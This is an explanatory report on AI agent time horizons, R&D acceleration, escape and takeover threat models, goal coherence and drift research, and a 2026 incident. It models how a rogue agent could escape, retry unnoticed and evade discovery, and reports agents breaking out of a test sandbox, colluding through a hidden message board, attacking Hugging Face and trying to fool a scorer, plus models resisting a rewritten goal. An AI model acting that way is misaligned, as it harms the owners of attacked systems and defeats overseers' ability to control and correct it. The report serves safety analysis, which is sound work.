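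The size of the gap matters less if it stays constant. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, agents would finish tasks of a given length in real work about 20 months after they did so in tests. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. His evidence covers a few months at one company, and OpenAI changed its method between its September and November reports, so it is too early to tell whether this is a slower trend or a short pause.

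### Will horizons keep doubling?

The pace of growth depends on how fast developers can improve their models, and agents now do part of that work. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff studied the effect inside Anthropic, with access to scores of unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and interviews with employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be 1.3 to 3 times.

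Progress on Anthropic's own index of test scores has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty. If horizons keep rising in step with such scores, as under Naam's rule of thumb, those of Anthropic's models would now be doubling in about half the time they took before.

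The public cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The remaining evidence includes informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these polls little weight because employees put little effort into their answers and a speedup for one person does not mean an equal speedup for the company. METR also acknowledges that the index may exaggerate real improvement, since it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years before.

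The speed-up is hard to see in publicly available models. The blogger Zvi (thezvi) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. The case for a lasting change depends on Anthropic's unreleased models. Sources also disagree about the cause. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power is not responsible, while Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which greater spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speed-up.

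*METR Time Horizons*, an older post written after METR's January figures, estimates that growth rose from threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold, and predicts that it will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been increasing the share of computing power devoted to reinforcement learning, which started small. Once that share is sizeable, they can't keep multiplying it so quickly. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But it says it is not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

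In response to the study, the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" some time in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This is an AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it. Before the study, even the group member with the shortest timelines gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Such an AI would have to be good at deciding which experiments and tests are worth running. Ten days after the forecast appeared, METR reported that its researchers had found no useful tests among those the models designed.

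## What do the task-horizon trends imply for an escape or takeover plan?

Estimating an agent's chances at a job from its time horizon requires knowing how long the job would take a skilled person. One simulated task that resembles part of an escape would take an estimated 20 hours, and agents now finish it in some of their attempts. There is no such estimate for a takeover.

### The stages of a rogue plan

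A rogue plan has roughly four stages. The agent leaves its developer's control, survives outside it, gains resources such as money and computing power, and finally takes power on a scale that people cannot reverse. Mistakes tend to have worse consequences for the agent as the plan goes on. A failed attempt to leave may look like an ordinary software fault, in which case the agent returns to its commercial work and can try again. An agent that has already escaped is harder to mistake for a fault, because anyone who finds it knows that it shouldn't be there. If it challenges people openly and fails, it may not be able to try again.

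Some agents would not need to escape. A thief could steal a model's weights, and some developers publish theirs for anyone to download.

METR described how the middle stages might reinforce each other in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). An agent outside human control earns money and spends it on computing power to run more copies of itself, which then earn more money. METR found no decisive barrier to this kind of growth, but it was considering agents far more capable than those of the time. METR (2026) later measured a 50% horizon of six to nine minutes for GPT-4o, one of the leading models of 2024, depending on the software used to run the tests.

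### Tests of the early stages

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured some of the skills an agent would need to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. Models' success rate on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The tests cover separate skills under controlled conditions, and an agent would need all of them to carry out a whole plan, so the 60% figure is not a model's chance of replicating itself in the real world. An agent that had to pass four such tests in a row, with a 60% chance at each, would succeed only 13% of the time, though it would do better if it could retry the ones it failed.

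AISI also tests agents on a single long task, in which they must break into a simulated company network and work through it in 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version of the model finished it in six of ten. In the simple compounding model, those results imply a success rate per step of about 96.3% for the earlier version and 98.4% for the later one, so a gain of about two percentage points per step would be enough to double the success rate for the full attack.

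Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the later version was better. A model with a true success rate of 45% would succeed in three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and in six or more about as often. The test was also easier than a real attack in that nobody was defending the network and an agent lost nothing by setting off an alarm. Still, both versions completed a chain of steps that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours, so the length of such a task is no longer enough to stop an agent.

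### Why nobody knows how long a takeover is

METR measures a task's length by timing people who complete it. It cannot measure a takeover by an escaped agent this way, even with more testing, because there is no comparable successful human attempt to time. People have seized governments, but usually with soldiers or officials already on their side, which an escaped agent would not have.

A plan's total length might also be the wrong quantity to measure. Suppose a plan would take a human a year but divides into 50 week-long tasks. An agent that finishes week-long tasks half the time would have almost no chance of completing all 50 on the first try, but if it could check each one and redo the failures, it would need only about 100 attempts in total. It would need a year-long horizon only if the work could not be divided up or checked along the way.

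Without measurements, people rely on judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who expects AI systems produced by a feedback loop of AI improving AI to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Mother Jones adds that many premises of these arguments are hotly contested, and that even within the AI safety community, most people think such extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

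Cotra's prediction concerns systems so much more capable than people that today's estimates of difficulty would no longer apply, so it doesn't depend on how long a takeover would take. The horizon trend is more useful for thinking about agents only somewhat better than current ones.

### Extending the trend

Even without knowing how long the plan would take, we can ask when agents will finish jobs of a given length. METR's older tasks could reliably measure horizons of up to 16 hours. A 16-hour horizon has to double 3.4 times to reach a work-month (about 167 hours) and 7.0 times to reach a work-year (about 2,000 hours).

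Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a newer but second-hand figure. He cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours and the figure is a 50% horizon, 2.1 doublings remain to reach a work-month and 5.6 to reach a work-year. The newer figure fits the older one fairly well, since a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026 would have grown to about 35 hours by September at that pace.

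The table shows how many months each goal would take if horizons double every 3.6 months, and if the doubling time returns to the seven months METR measured over the whole period since 2019.

| Starting horizon | Work-month, fast trend | Work-month, slow trend | Work-year, fast trend | Work-year, slow trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success, 16 hours (May 2026) | 12 | 24 | 25 | 49 |
| 50% success, 40 hours (September 2026) | 7 | 14 | 20 | 40 |
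| 80% success, 4 hours (early 2026) | 19 | 38 | 32 | 63 |
| 80% success on OpenAI's own work, 16 minutes (October 2026) | 33 | 65 | 46 | 90 |

If we count from GPT-6 Astra's release, the 50% horizon would reach a work-month between April and November 2027, and a work-year between May 2028 and December 2029. The 80% rows use figures from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks and for agents doing research at OpenAI. An 80% horizon of a work-year could arrive before the end of 2028 or well into the 2030s, depending on which of these two sets of figures is the better guide to a rogue plan.

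Even the slow trend may be too fast for the last row. The fitted 80% horizon for OpenAI's own work rose by only about 30% between March and October 2026. At that rate, the horizon would take about 14 years to reach a work-month. A small change in the success rates would change this estimate greatly, so a few months of data can't establish much.

Forecasters have recently erred in the other direction, by underestimating progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes the METR staff member's forecast from early 2026 that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR had measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the staff member raised the guess to more than 100 hours. If the work-week figure is right, agents reached the 40-hour high end of the original forecast almost four months before the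 end of the year. On the fast trend, they would reach about 85 hours by the end of December, which is still below the revised guess.

Nobody knows the current 99% horizon well enough to predict when it will reach a given length, even if it grows as fast as the other horizons, as METR expects. For Claude Opus 4.5, the constant-hazard and Weibull curves gave values that differ by a factor of 16, or four doublings. The choice of curve alone would therefore move any predicted date by 14 months on the fast trend or 28 on the slow one.

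An agent can also succeed at plans much longer than its horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would finish a work-month task about 6% of the time if its hazard rate were constant, and about 19% of the time on a METR-type curve with *b* = 1. For a work-year task, its chance of success would be practically zero under the constant-hazard model, about 1 in 1,400 on the Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6, and about 1 in 50 on the METR-type curve. Odds of 1 in 50 are less reassuring if an agent can try many times.

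### Success over repeated attempts

Let *a* be the chance that a single attempt at a rogue plan succeeds, and *d* the chance that people discover it and stop the agent for good. In all other cases, the attempt fails harmlessly and the agent is back where it began. Its chance of eventual success, *P*, is then

*P* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *d*)*P*, or *P* = *a*/(*a* + *d*)

Suppose an agent keeps trying until it either succeeds or is discovered. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 20% chance of discovery, the agent will eventually succeed about 5% of the time. If further development raises the chance of success to 20% and lowers the chance of discovery to 5%, it will eventually succeed 80% of the time. It would then need only four attempts on average to reach one outcome or the other, although four in five attempts would still fail.

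The self-defeat argument depends on every failure either ending the plan or exposing it. In the formula, *a* and *d* would then add up to 1, so *P* would equal *a*, and people could learn most of what they need to know from the agent's horizon. But if some failures are harmless to the agent, it can try again, and *P* can be much higher than *a*. An agent with a 1% chance of success and a 0.1% chance of discovery per attempt would eventually succeed 91% of the time. It would need about 90 attempts, so this matters most in the early stages, where a failed attempt can pass for a fault and does the agent little harm.

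A longer horizon raises *a*, but its effect on *d* depends on how people discover rogue agents. If they usually do so by noticing clumsy mistakes, commercial gains in reliability also lower *d*, which helps the agent further. But *d* may hardly change if people usually notice traces that even a perfect attempt would leave, such as unexplained use of computing power. A developer can raise *d* through better monitoring without making its agents worse at their jobs.

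However, monitoring alone is not enough if each attempt is too likely to succeed. To keep the eventual chance of success at or below 10%, people have to catch the agent in at least nine attempts for every one that succeeds. If it succeeds in 1% of attempts, they need to catch it in at least 9%. If it succeeds in 20%, catching every failed attempt still leaves it a 20% chance, so people would have to prevent attempts or make them harder.

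The formula also assumes that every discovery stops the agent for good. To account for the earlier worry that people would shrug off a failed escape, the formula can count only the discoveries that lead them to stop the agent permanently. If only half do, the agent with odds of 1% and 20% eventually succeeds 9% of the time instead of 5%.

Other assumptions favour the defenders. People may tighten security after noticing traces of an attempt, even if they don't know what caused them. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of success. If the chance of discovery stays at 5% per attempt, the agent has an 80% chance of eventually succeeding. If the chance of discovery starts at 5% but doubles after each failure, that falls to 54%. The agent may also lack a skill the plan requires, which would make retrying useless. An even chance of this would reduce the 80% to 40%.

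### Many copies at once

Developers and customers run many copies of the same model, so a rogue plan might involve more than one. Whether the extra copies help depends on how much one copy's failure affects the others. The table assumes that each copy makes one independent attempt, with a 20% chance of success and a 5% chance of discovery. In the middle column, a discovery stops only the copy caught. In the last column, a single discovery leads people to shut down every copy before any can finish.

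| Number of copies | Chance that at least one succeeds if discovery stops one copy | Chance if discovery stops all copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 54% |
| 10 | 89% | 54% |
| 20 | 99% | 36% |
| 50 | more than 99% | 8% |

When one failure alerts everyone, a few copies still improve the odds, but beyond about ten, each additional copy is more likely to give the plan away than to complete it. titotal's warning shots depend on this effect. A group of agents could avoid it by letting only a few copies act, but they would need to coordinate, and one overconfident copy could still spoil the plan.

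Real copies of a model would share many weaknesses, so extra attempts would add less than the table suggests. If the copies all wait for the same opportunity, there may be no early failure to warn people.

Copies also cost money. OpenAI's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour working days for each researcher every day in October, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), while the median researcher's bill was about $2,400 a day at list prices. Dividing that bill by 5.7 gives roughly $420 for eight hours of an agent's work. At that price, fifty copies running day and night would cost about $63,000 a day. An escaped agent would pay for hardware but not OpenAI's profit margin, so its bill might be much lower. It would still need a large income or stolen computing power, and people look for signs of both.

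### What a rogue plan lacks

The calculations so far have assumed that an agent is as good at a rogue plan as at a paid job of the same length. This is doubtful, because developers train agents on thousands of programming jobs but not on takeovers, and an agent would risk discovery each time it rehearsed a takeover in secret.

*How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original chart used only 14 tasks in one part of its range, and that METR had published descriptions of the larger collection they came from. A developer could commission training material for similar tasks and lengthen its model's measured horizon without making the model much better at anything else. Whether or not any developer has done this, a horizon measured on familiar kinds of work may be a poor guide to how a model handles unfamiliar kinds.

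However, the same post notes that most tasks in that range involve machine learning or cybersecurity competitions, in which players break into a system to find hidden information. OpenAI has said that it trains its models for such skills. An agent could use them to escape its developer's control, so commercial training may have given it a lot of practice for the early steps of a rogue plan and very little for the later ones.

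An agent attempting a takeover would also get little feedback. If it has aroused suspicion, it may get no signal comparable to a failed test until it loses access. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) cites MIT Technology Review's explanation that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. A takeover plan has both problems, since an agent could spend months cultivating an ally without knowing whether it had worked.

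METR's tasks have no opponents, whereas an escape or takeover plan would face people who respond to it. METR itself says, in the passage that Witkin quotes, that competing with other agents would probably make a task harder. Unlike a software bug, a security team can adapt to what the agent does. If it finds an intruder, it may change the passwords, watch quietly to learn more, or ask other companies for help. Each response can cause a step that used to work to fail. In the compounding model, opponents lower per-step reliability and undo some of the agent's repairs.

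### How long a handicap would last

Even if these handicaps are large, they might not protect people for long. If an agent's horizon on a rogue plan is always one tenth of its horizon on paid work, the rogue horizon is 3.3 doublings behind, or about 12 months on the fast trend and 23 on the slow one. A hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, as Naam acknowledges.

In the study by Rahman and colleagues, for example, agents recovered after a first mistake 72% of the time in programming but 19% in computer use, where feedback was scarcer. If losing feedback lowered a rogue agent's recovery rate by that much, the share of its errors left unrepaired would rise from 28% to 81%. In the simple model, its horizon would shrink to about a third of its length. That loss equals about five and a half months of progress on the fast trend, or eleven on the slow one.

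The self-defeat argument can last only if the handicap keeps growing or the plan includes steps that no amount of general progress makes possible. The handicap could keep growing if defenders also use better AI, so that opposition grows as agents improve. It could also keep growing if developers continue to improve agents at checkable work but make little progress elsewhere, which is how Naam interprets the widening gap between tests and real work. Some steps may stay impossible because they depend on people who will not cooperate whatever an agent offers them, though nobody has shown that a takeover requires such a step.

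An agent's speed also matters, because a faster agent leaves people less time to notice and respond. METR found that agents usually work faster than people. An agent that worked five times as fast, without breaks, would finish a year of full-time human work in about 17 days. It loses this advantage whenever the plan has to wait for something slow, such as a bank, a delivery or a human ally's decision.

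### Paid work that resembles a rogue plan

Customers also want help with jobs that have opponents, unfamiliar conditions and vague goals. A company might use an agent to defend its network against attackers or negotiate with a supplier. Every new customer has software and habits that are new to the agent. According to Lee, people in workplaces often have to find out what needs doing, their goals change during a project, and they may disagree afterwards about whether it went well. An agent that could handle all this would be worth much more than one that only repairs programs, so developers have a strong reason to train agents to do so.

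In November 2026, the best AI agents could reportedly finish week-long tasks with checkable answers, but two results from that month show that models still fell short on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its AI capabilities index. Models also designed AI evaluations for Kinniment and colleagues, who did not find them useful.

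OpenAI's researchers report a similar weakness. In *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, staff said that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, even though agents were doing far more of the work. The researchers thought they were better than agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One of them doubted that this advantage would last. Agents had already suggested important ideas to at least one member of the team that handles early training.

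The later stages of a rogue plan would also require an agent to choose what to try next with little evidence and no known right answer to check against. Agents that remain weak at this might escape and then fail to achieve much. But the same weakness keeps them from doing the most valuable work in an AI company, so developers have a commercial reason to fix it, and OpenAI is openly trying to build an automated researcher. The early stages require much less of this judgement. Breaking into a network and keeping a program running are technical tasks with fairly clear signs of success, and are similar to work that developers already train agents to do.

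## Do more capable agents pursue goals more consistently?

An agent carrying out a rogue plan needs to keep pursuing the same goal as well as make few errors. A shop's bookkeeping agent could start copying itself to an outside computer, make no technical mistakes, and still fail because it goes back to reconciling invoices before the copy is finished.

In the compounding model, suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and keeps its aim from one step to the next with probability *g*. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then (*pg*)ⁿ. If *p* is 99.9% and *g* is 99%, its 50% horizon is about 63 steps. Cutting its error rate from 0.1% to 0.01% per step adds only about six steps, because nearly all its failures come from losing its aim. If rogue aims were this unstable, greater accuracy would do little to help a rogue agent complete a long plan.

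Time horizons are affected by both kinds of failure. An agent that finishes a twelve-hour job has avoided fatal errors and stuck to the job, so the growth in time horizons is evidence that agents now hold assigned goals for longer. It is weaker evidence about how long they would hold goals that nobody assigned.

### The hot mess hypothesis

In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, an idea he named the "hot mess theory of intelligence". He argued that many accounts of AI risk assume the opposite, that a superintelligent AI would pursue a single goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. As evidence for his theory, he pointed to people, who are apparently the cleverest animals and who constantly change their goals and undermine their own plans. He also thought that complex systems are harder to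 control than simple ones, so making a system serve one goal should get harder as the system becomes more intelligent.

To test the idea, he recruited 14 scientists who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked the entries by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Among living creatures, institutions and AI models alike, the entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

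Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment and gave several reasons for caution. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may not all have been judging the same thing. They may also have mistaken behaviour they didn't understand for incoherence. A crow, for example, might be as coherent as a sea anemone but have motives that are harder for people to understand. The trend could also reverse if an AI became intelligent enough to make itself more consistent.

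Even if the trend is real, a less coherent agent can be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If capability rises tenfold while the coherent share halves, the agent becomes five times as effective. One reader commenting on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* pointed out that people kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain, even if the amoebas are more consistent than they are.

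Another reader argued that training selects for the product of intelligence and coherence. Incoherent agents will struggle to take over the world, but also to compete for customers. Developers would therefore have a commercial reason to fix inconsistent aims as well as errors, which challenges the argument that a rogue agent would defeat itself.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced most of the opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein is a co-author of the paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The researchers gave a model the same task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and divided its error into two parts:

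Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. If the right answer to a question is A, a model that always answers B has bias but no variance. A model that answers A, B, C and D about equally often has both bias and a lot of variance. Incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

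The study, from summer 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. In every setting, incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions.

Harder tasks usually take longer, so difficulty might explain the pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same task. Attempts longer than the median were about as successful as shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4.

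Making a model larger had mixed effects on incoherence. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

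Hägele and colleagues conclude that capable AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. In a blog post about their paper, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

They make an exception for goals that developers reward by mistake. They worry that a more capable model will pursue such a goal more consistently, because its other errors will shrink towards zero. For example, a bookkeeping agent that is rewarded whenever the accounts balance might become very reliable at inventing entries to balance them.

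### A larger share of a smaller error

Agents' errors can become more incoherent even as the agents complete longer tasks, because incoherence describes only the errors they still make. The table compares two imaginary agents.

| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Share of error from variance | 50% | 80% |
| Error from variance | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Error from bias | 0.20 | 0.02 |

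The stronger agent's inconsistent errors have fallen by 60% and its consistent errors by 90%. It is still more incoherent, because inconsistent errors make up a larger share of those that remain.

Pass-or-fail tests make this effect especially strong. If an agent passes a test with probability *q*, its error is 1 − *q* and its variance is *q*(1 − *q*), so its incoherence is *q*. An agent that improves from passing 20% of the time to passing 90% goes from 20% incoherence to 90%, even though its results have become more predictable. Hägele and colleagues scored software repairs by which tests the code passed, so high incoherence on those repairs can partly reflect success. The effect doesn't explain why incoherence rises on longer tasks, where success rates usually fall.

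Developers can also reduce variance without changing the model, by combining several attempts. Averaging four independent answers from the stronger agent would cut its variance from 0.08 to 0.02 and leave its bias at 0.02. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with o4-mini, averaging up to 32 answers to each science question. But an agent can't average four emails it has already sent, so averaging would help less with a takeover plan than with exam questions.

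### Do inconsistent answers reveal an unsteady aim?

The blogger RobertM objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that this definition of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. By this measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent. A superb model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost completely incoherent, but RobertM sees no reason to think it couldn't pursue a harmful goal. RobertM also accuses the paper of emphasising the results in which larger models were more incoherent. In another family of models, Gemma 3, incoherence fell as the models got larger on four of five groups of questions.

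In the discussion, one of the paper's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment. The author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and the current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". A further reply defended the main idea, arguing that if a model with very little bias pursued a goal it was not trained to pursue, the goal would probably differ between copies and change over time.

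That reply goes beyond what the experiments measured. They compared separate attempts at a task, whereas a rogue agent needs a steady aim within one attempt. An agent could pick a different harmful aim in each of 30 runs and stick to it until the end. Its results would look highly incoherent, but people would face 30 determined rogue agents. The measure is more relevant to a plan that requires many copies to cooperate, because copies with different aims would have less reason to help one another.

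The link between longer tasks and incoherence is also weaker evidence than it seems. One reader of RobertM's post noted that models make more mistakes on harder tasks, but that there is no reason to expect consistent misalignment to grow as well. If bias contributes 0.02 to the error on both short and long tasks, while variance rises from 0.02 to 0.08, incoherence rises from 50% to 80% even though any consistent tendency towards a wrong outcome is as strong as before.

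*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. A short chain of reasoning might lead to only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one could lead to any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers with any model, because of how the questions work.

RobertM also complains that the paper ignores AIs that deceive people about their aims. The authors reply that such an AI would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted, which counts as bias. RobertM answers that a deceptive AI could look friendly for as long as people were measuring it. This is a serious limit, since bias can be measured only if the AI acts on its aim during the test.

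Another reader defended the study as a modest start. An AI that was good at planning but had the wrong aim would tend to fail in the same way each time, so inconsistent failures are slight evidence that a model is not that kind of AI. Even this reader called the results "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable systems, which seems fair. Most of the tasks had a known right answer, none required a model to hold an aim of its own for long, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method reveals little about open-ended or hidden goals.

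*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests separating the results by type of failure. An agent may lose track of its goal during a long job, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and still choose badly. Researchers could identify the first type by repeating the goal just before the agent decides and checking whether it then chooses correctly. The post predicts that lost goals cause most of the measured incoherence, but offers no experiment to support this. If the prediction is right, a harness that regularly reminded the agent of its goal might fix much of the problem.

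### Experiments on goal drift

Goal drift is the gradual loss of an assigned goal over a long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by having agents manage a simulated investment fund. Each agent's assigned goal was either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, though none directly ordered it to switch.

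The drift score is the drop, under pressure, in the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. With brief instructions, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when told to maximise profits and between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to minimise emissions. Drift fell significantly when the instructions stressed that the assigned goal was the agent's "one and only goal". The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, but every model drifted at least a little in some settings.

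Drift can also create an unintended goal. In some runs, the agent had to pursue one goal temporarily, such as making money first to cut emissions later. The longer this phase lasted, the more the agents tended to keep pursuing the temporary goal afterwards. Arike and colleagues worry that an advanced agent might similarly adopt a useful intermediate goal, such as gaining money or power, as a permanent one. They found signs that agents increasingly copied the pattern of their earlier actions as the record of those actions grew longer.

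In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. The older GPT-4o-mini still drifted despite receiving the same emphatic instructions, so better instructions alone can't explain the difference.

The newer models did worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. Models that reasoned before acting resisted it better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version with a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered fully within ten steps. Many of the other models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell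 the unsuitable shares they already held.

These failures would matter to a rogue agent, which might inherit notes or half-finished work from another copy. They also show that an agent can identify a goal correctly without pursuing it consistently. However, Menon and colleagues ran each stock-trading test only ten times, and preliminary results from a simulated emergency room suggested the effect of a drifting record depends heavily on the setting.

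Sohl-Dickstein said in 2023 that he would be more worried about misaligned AI if intelligence and coherence started rising together. In the pressure test, newer and more capable models kept to their goals more steadily than an older one. This is a narrow test of assigned goals, but it measures persistence during a run more directly than repeated exam answers do.

### Would training against drift steady the wrong goals too?

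Customers have good reason to pay for agents that don't drift from their goals. In the discussion of the hot mess paper, a co-author argued that developers work hard to reduce total error but put little effort into changing how it splits between bias and variance. But developers do try to make agents stick to long jobs. Chen and colleagues define coherence as keeping actions consistent with one evolving goal and plan, which is a large part of what a customer buys.

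Menon and colleagues warn that this could remove a safeguard. They argue that deceptive agents can currently do less harm because they can't hold a goal over a long run, and that agents more resistant to drift might also resist correction. Arike and colleagues likewise consider scheming more dangerous when a model can follow a deceptive goal for longer. Neither team tested these claims on agents pursuing a goal that nobody had assigned them.

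One experiment by Menon and colleagues does bear on correction. An agent pursued profits for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make reducing emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did too. GPT-5.1 was among the best models at resisting drift and at accepting a new goal, so a model can do both, at least when the new goal appears in its instructions.

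The effect on an unintended goal may depend on its source. Suppose a bookkeeping agent picks up such a goal during a job, perhaps from a misleading email. Training the agent to return to its written instructions would tend to make the goal short-lived. A harness that summarised the agent's work might also drop the goal, unless the agent wrote it down where people could find it.

An aim that came from training would be harder to remove this way. It would be in the agent's weights at every step, so the agent could act on it without a reminder in the record. Practice at following written instructions might weaken the aim, or it might only teach the agent to follow instructions in situations like those in training. The agent would also learn to resume work after interruptions, ignore distractions and finish what it starts, which would help it pursue almost any aim.

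## What stopped the agents that exceeded their authority in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government each disclosed that agents under test had targeted real computer systems without permission. If the self-defeat argument is right, such agents should make mistakes that wreck their plans or get them caught. But people or security systems might also stop an agent that has made no serious mistake, or nobody might stop it and its developer might learn what happened only weeks later.

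### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other organisations. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them and meant each to work alone, without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), investigators from METR and the safety research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents had made contact through an improvised message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack.

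The trouble had begun two months earlier, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 8 May an agent in training couldn't finish its task without internet access, so it tried to get online, but failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and an internal team had noticed the forbidden internet access and an early message board. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, which they decided not to stop.

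On 4 July the agents made the kind of mistake that the self-defeat argument relies on when their traffic overloaded a shared internal system and brought it down. OpenAI investigated, found that agents had gained administrator access to the system, and took it offline. But the incident managers did not realise how important the message board was. Testing resumed on 7 July, and a day later a new set of agents had built another board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Neither the June alert nor the July outage would count towards *d* in the *a*/(*a* + *d*) formula, because *d* includes only discoveries that stop an agent for good.

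A different mistake helped cause the attack on Hugging Face. Between 30% and 40% of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Within hours, agents stuck on these tasks found a way to work out the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had concluded from a paper about the test that an automatic scorer would check how they got their answers and disqualify them. They spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the answers they already had.

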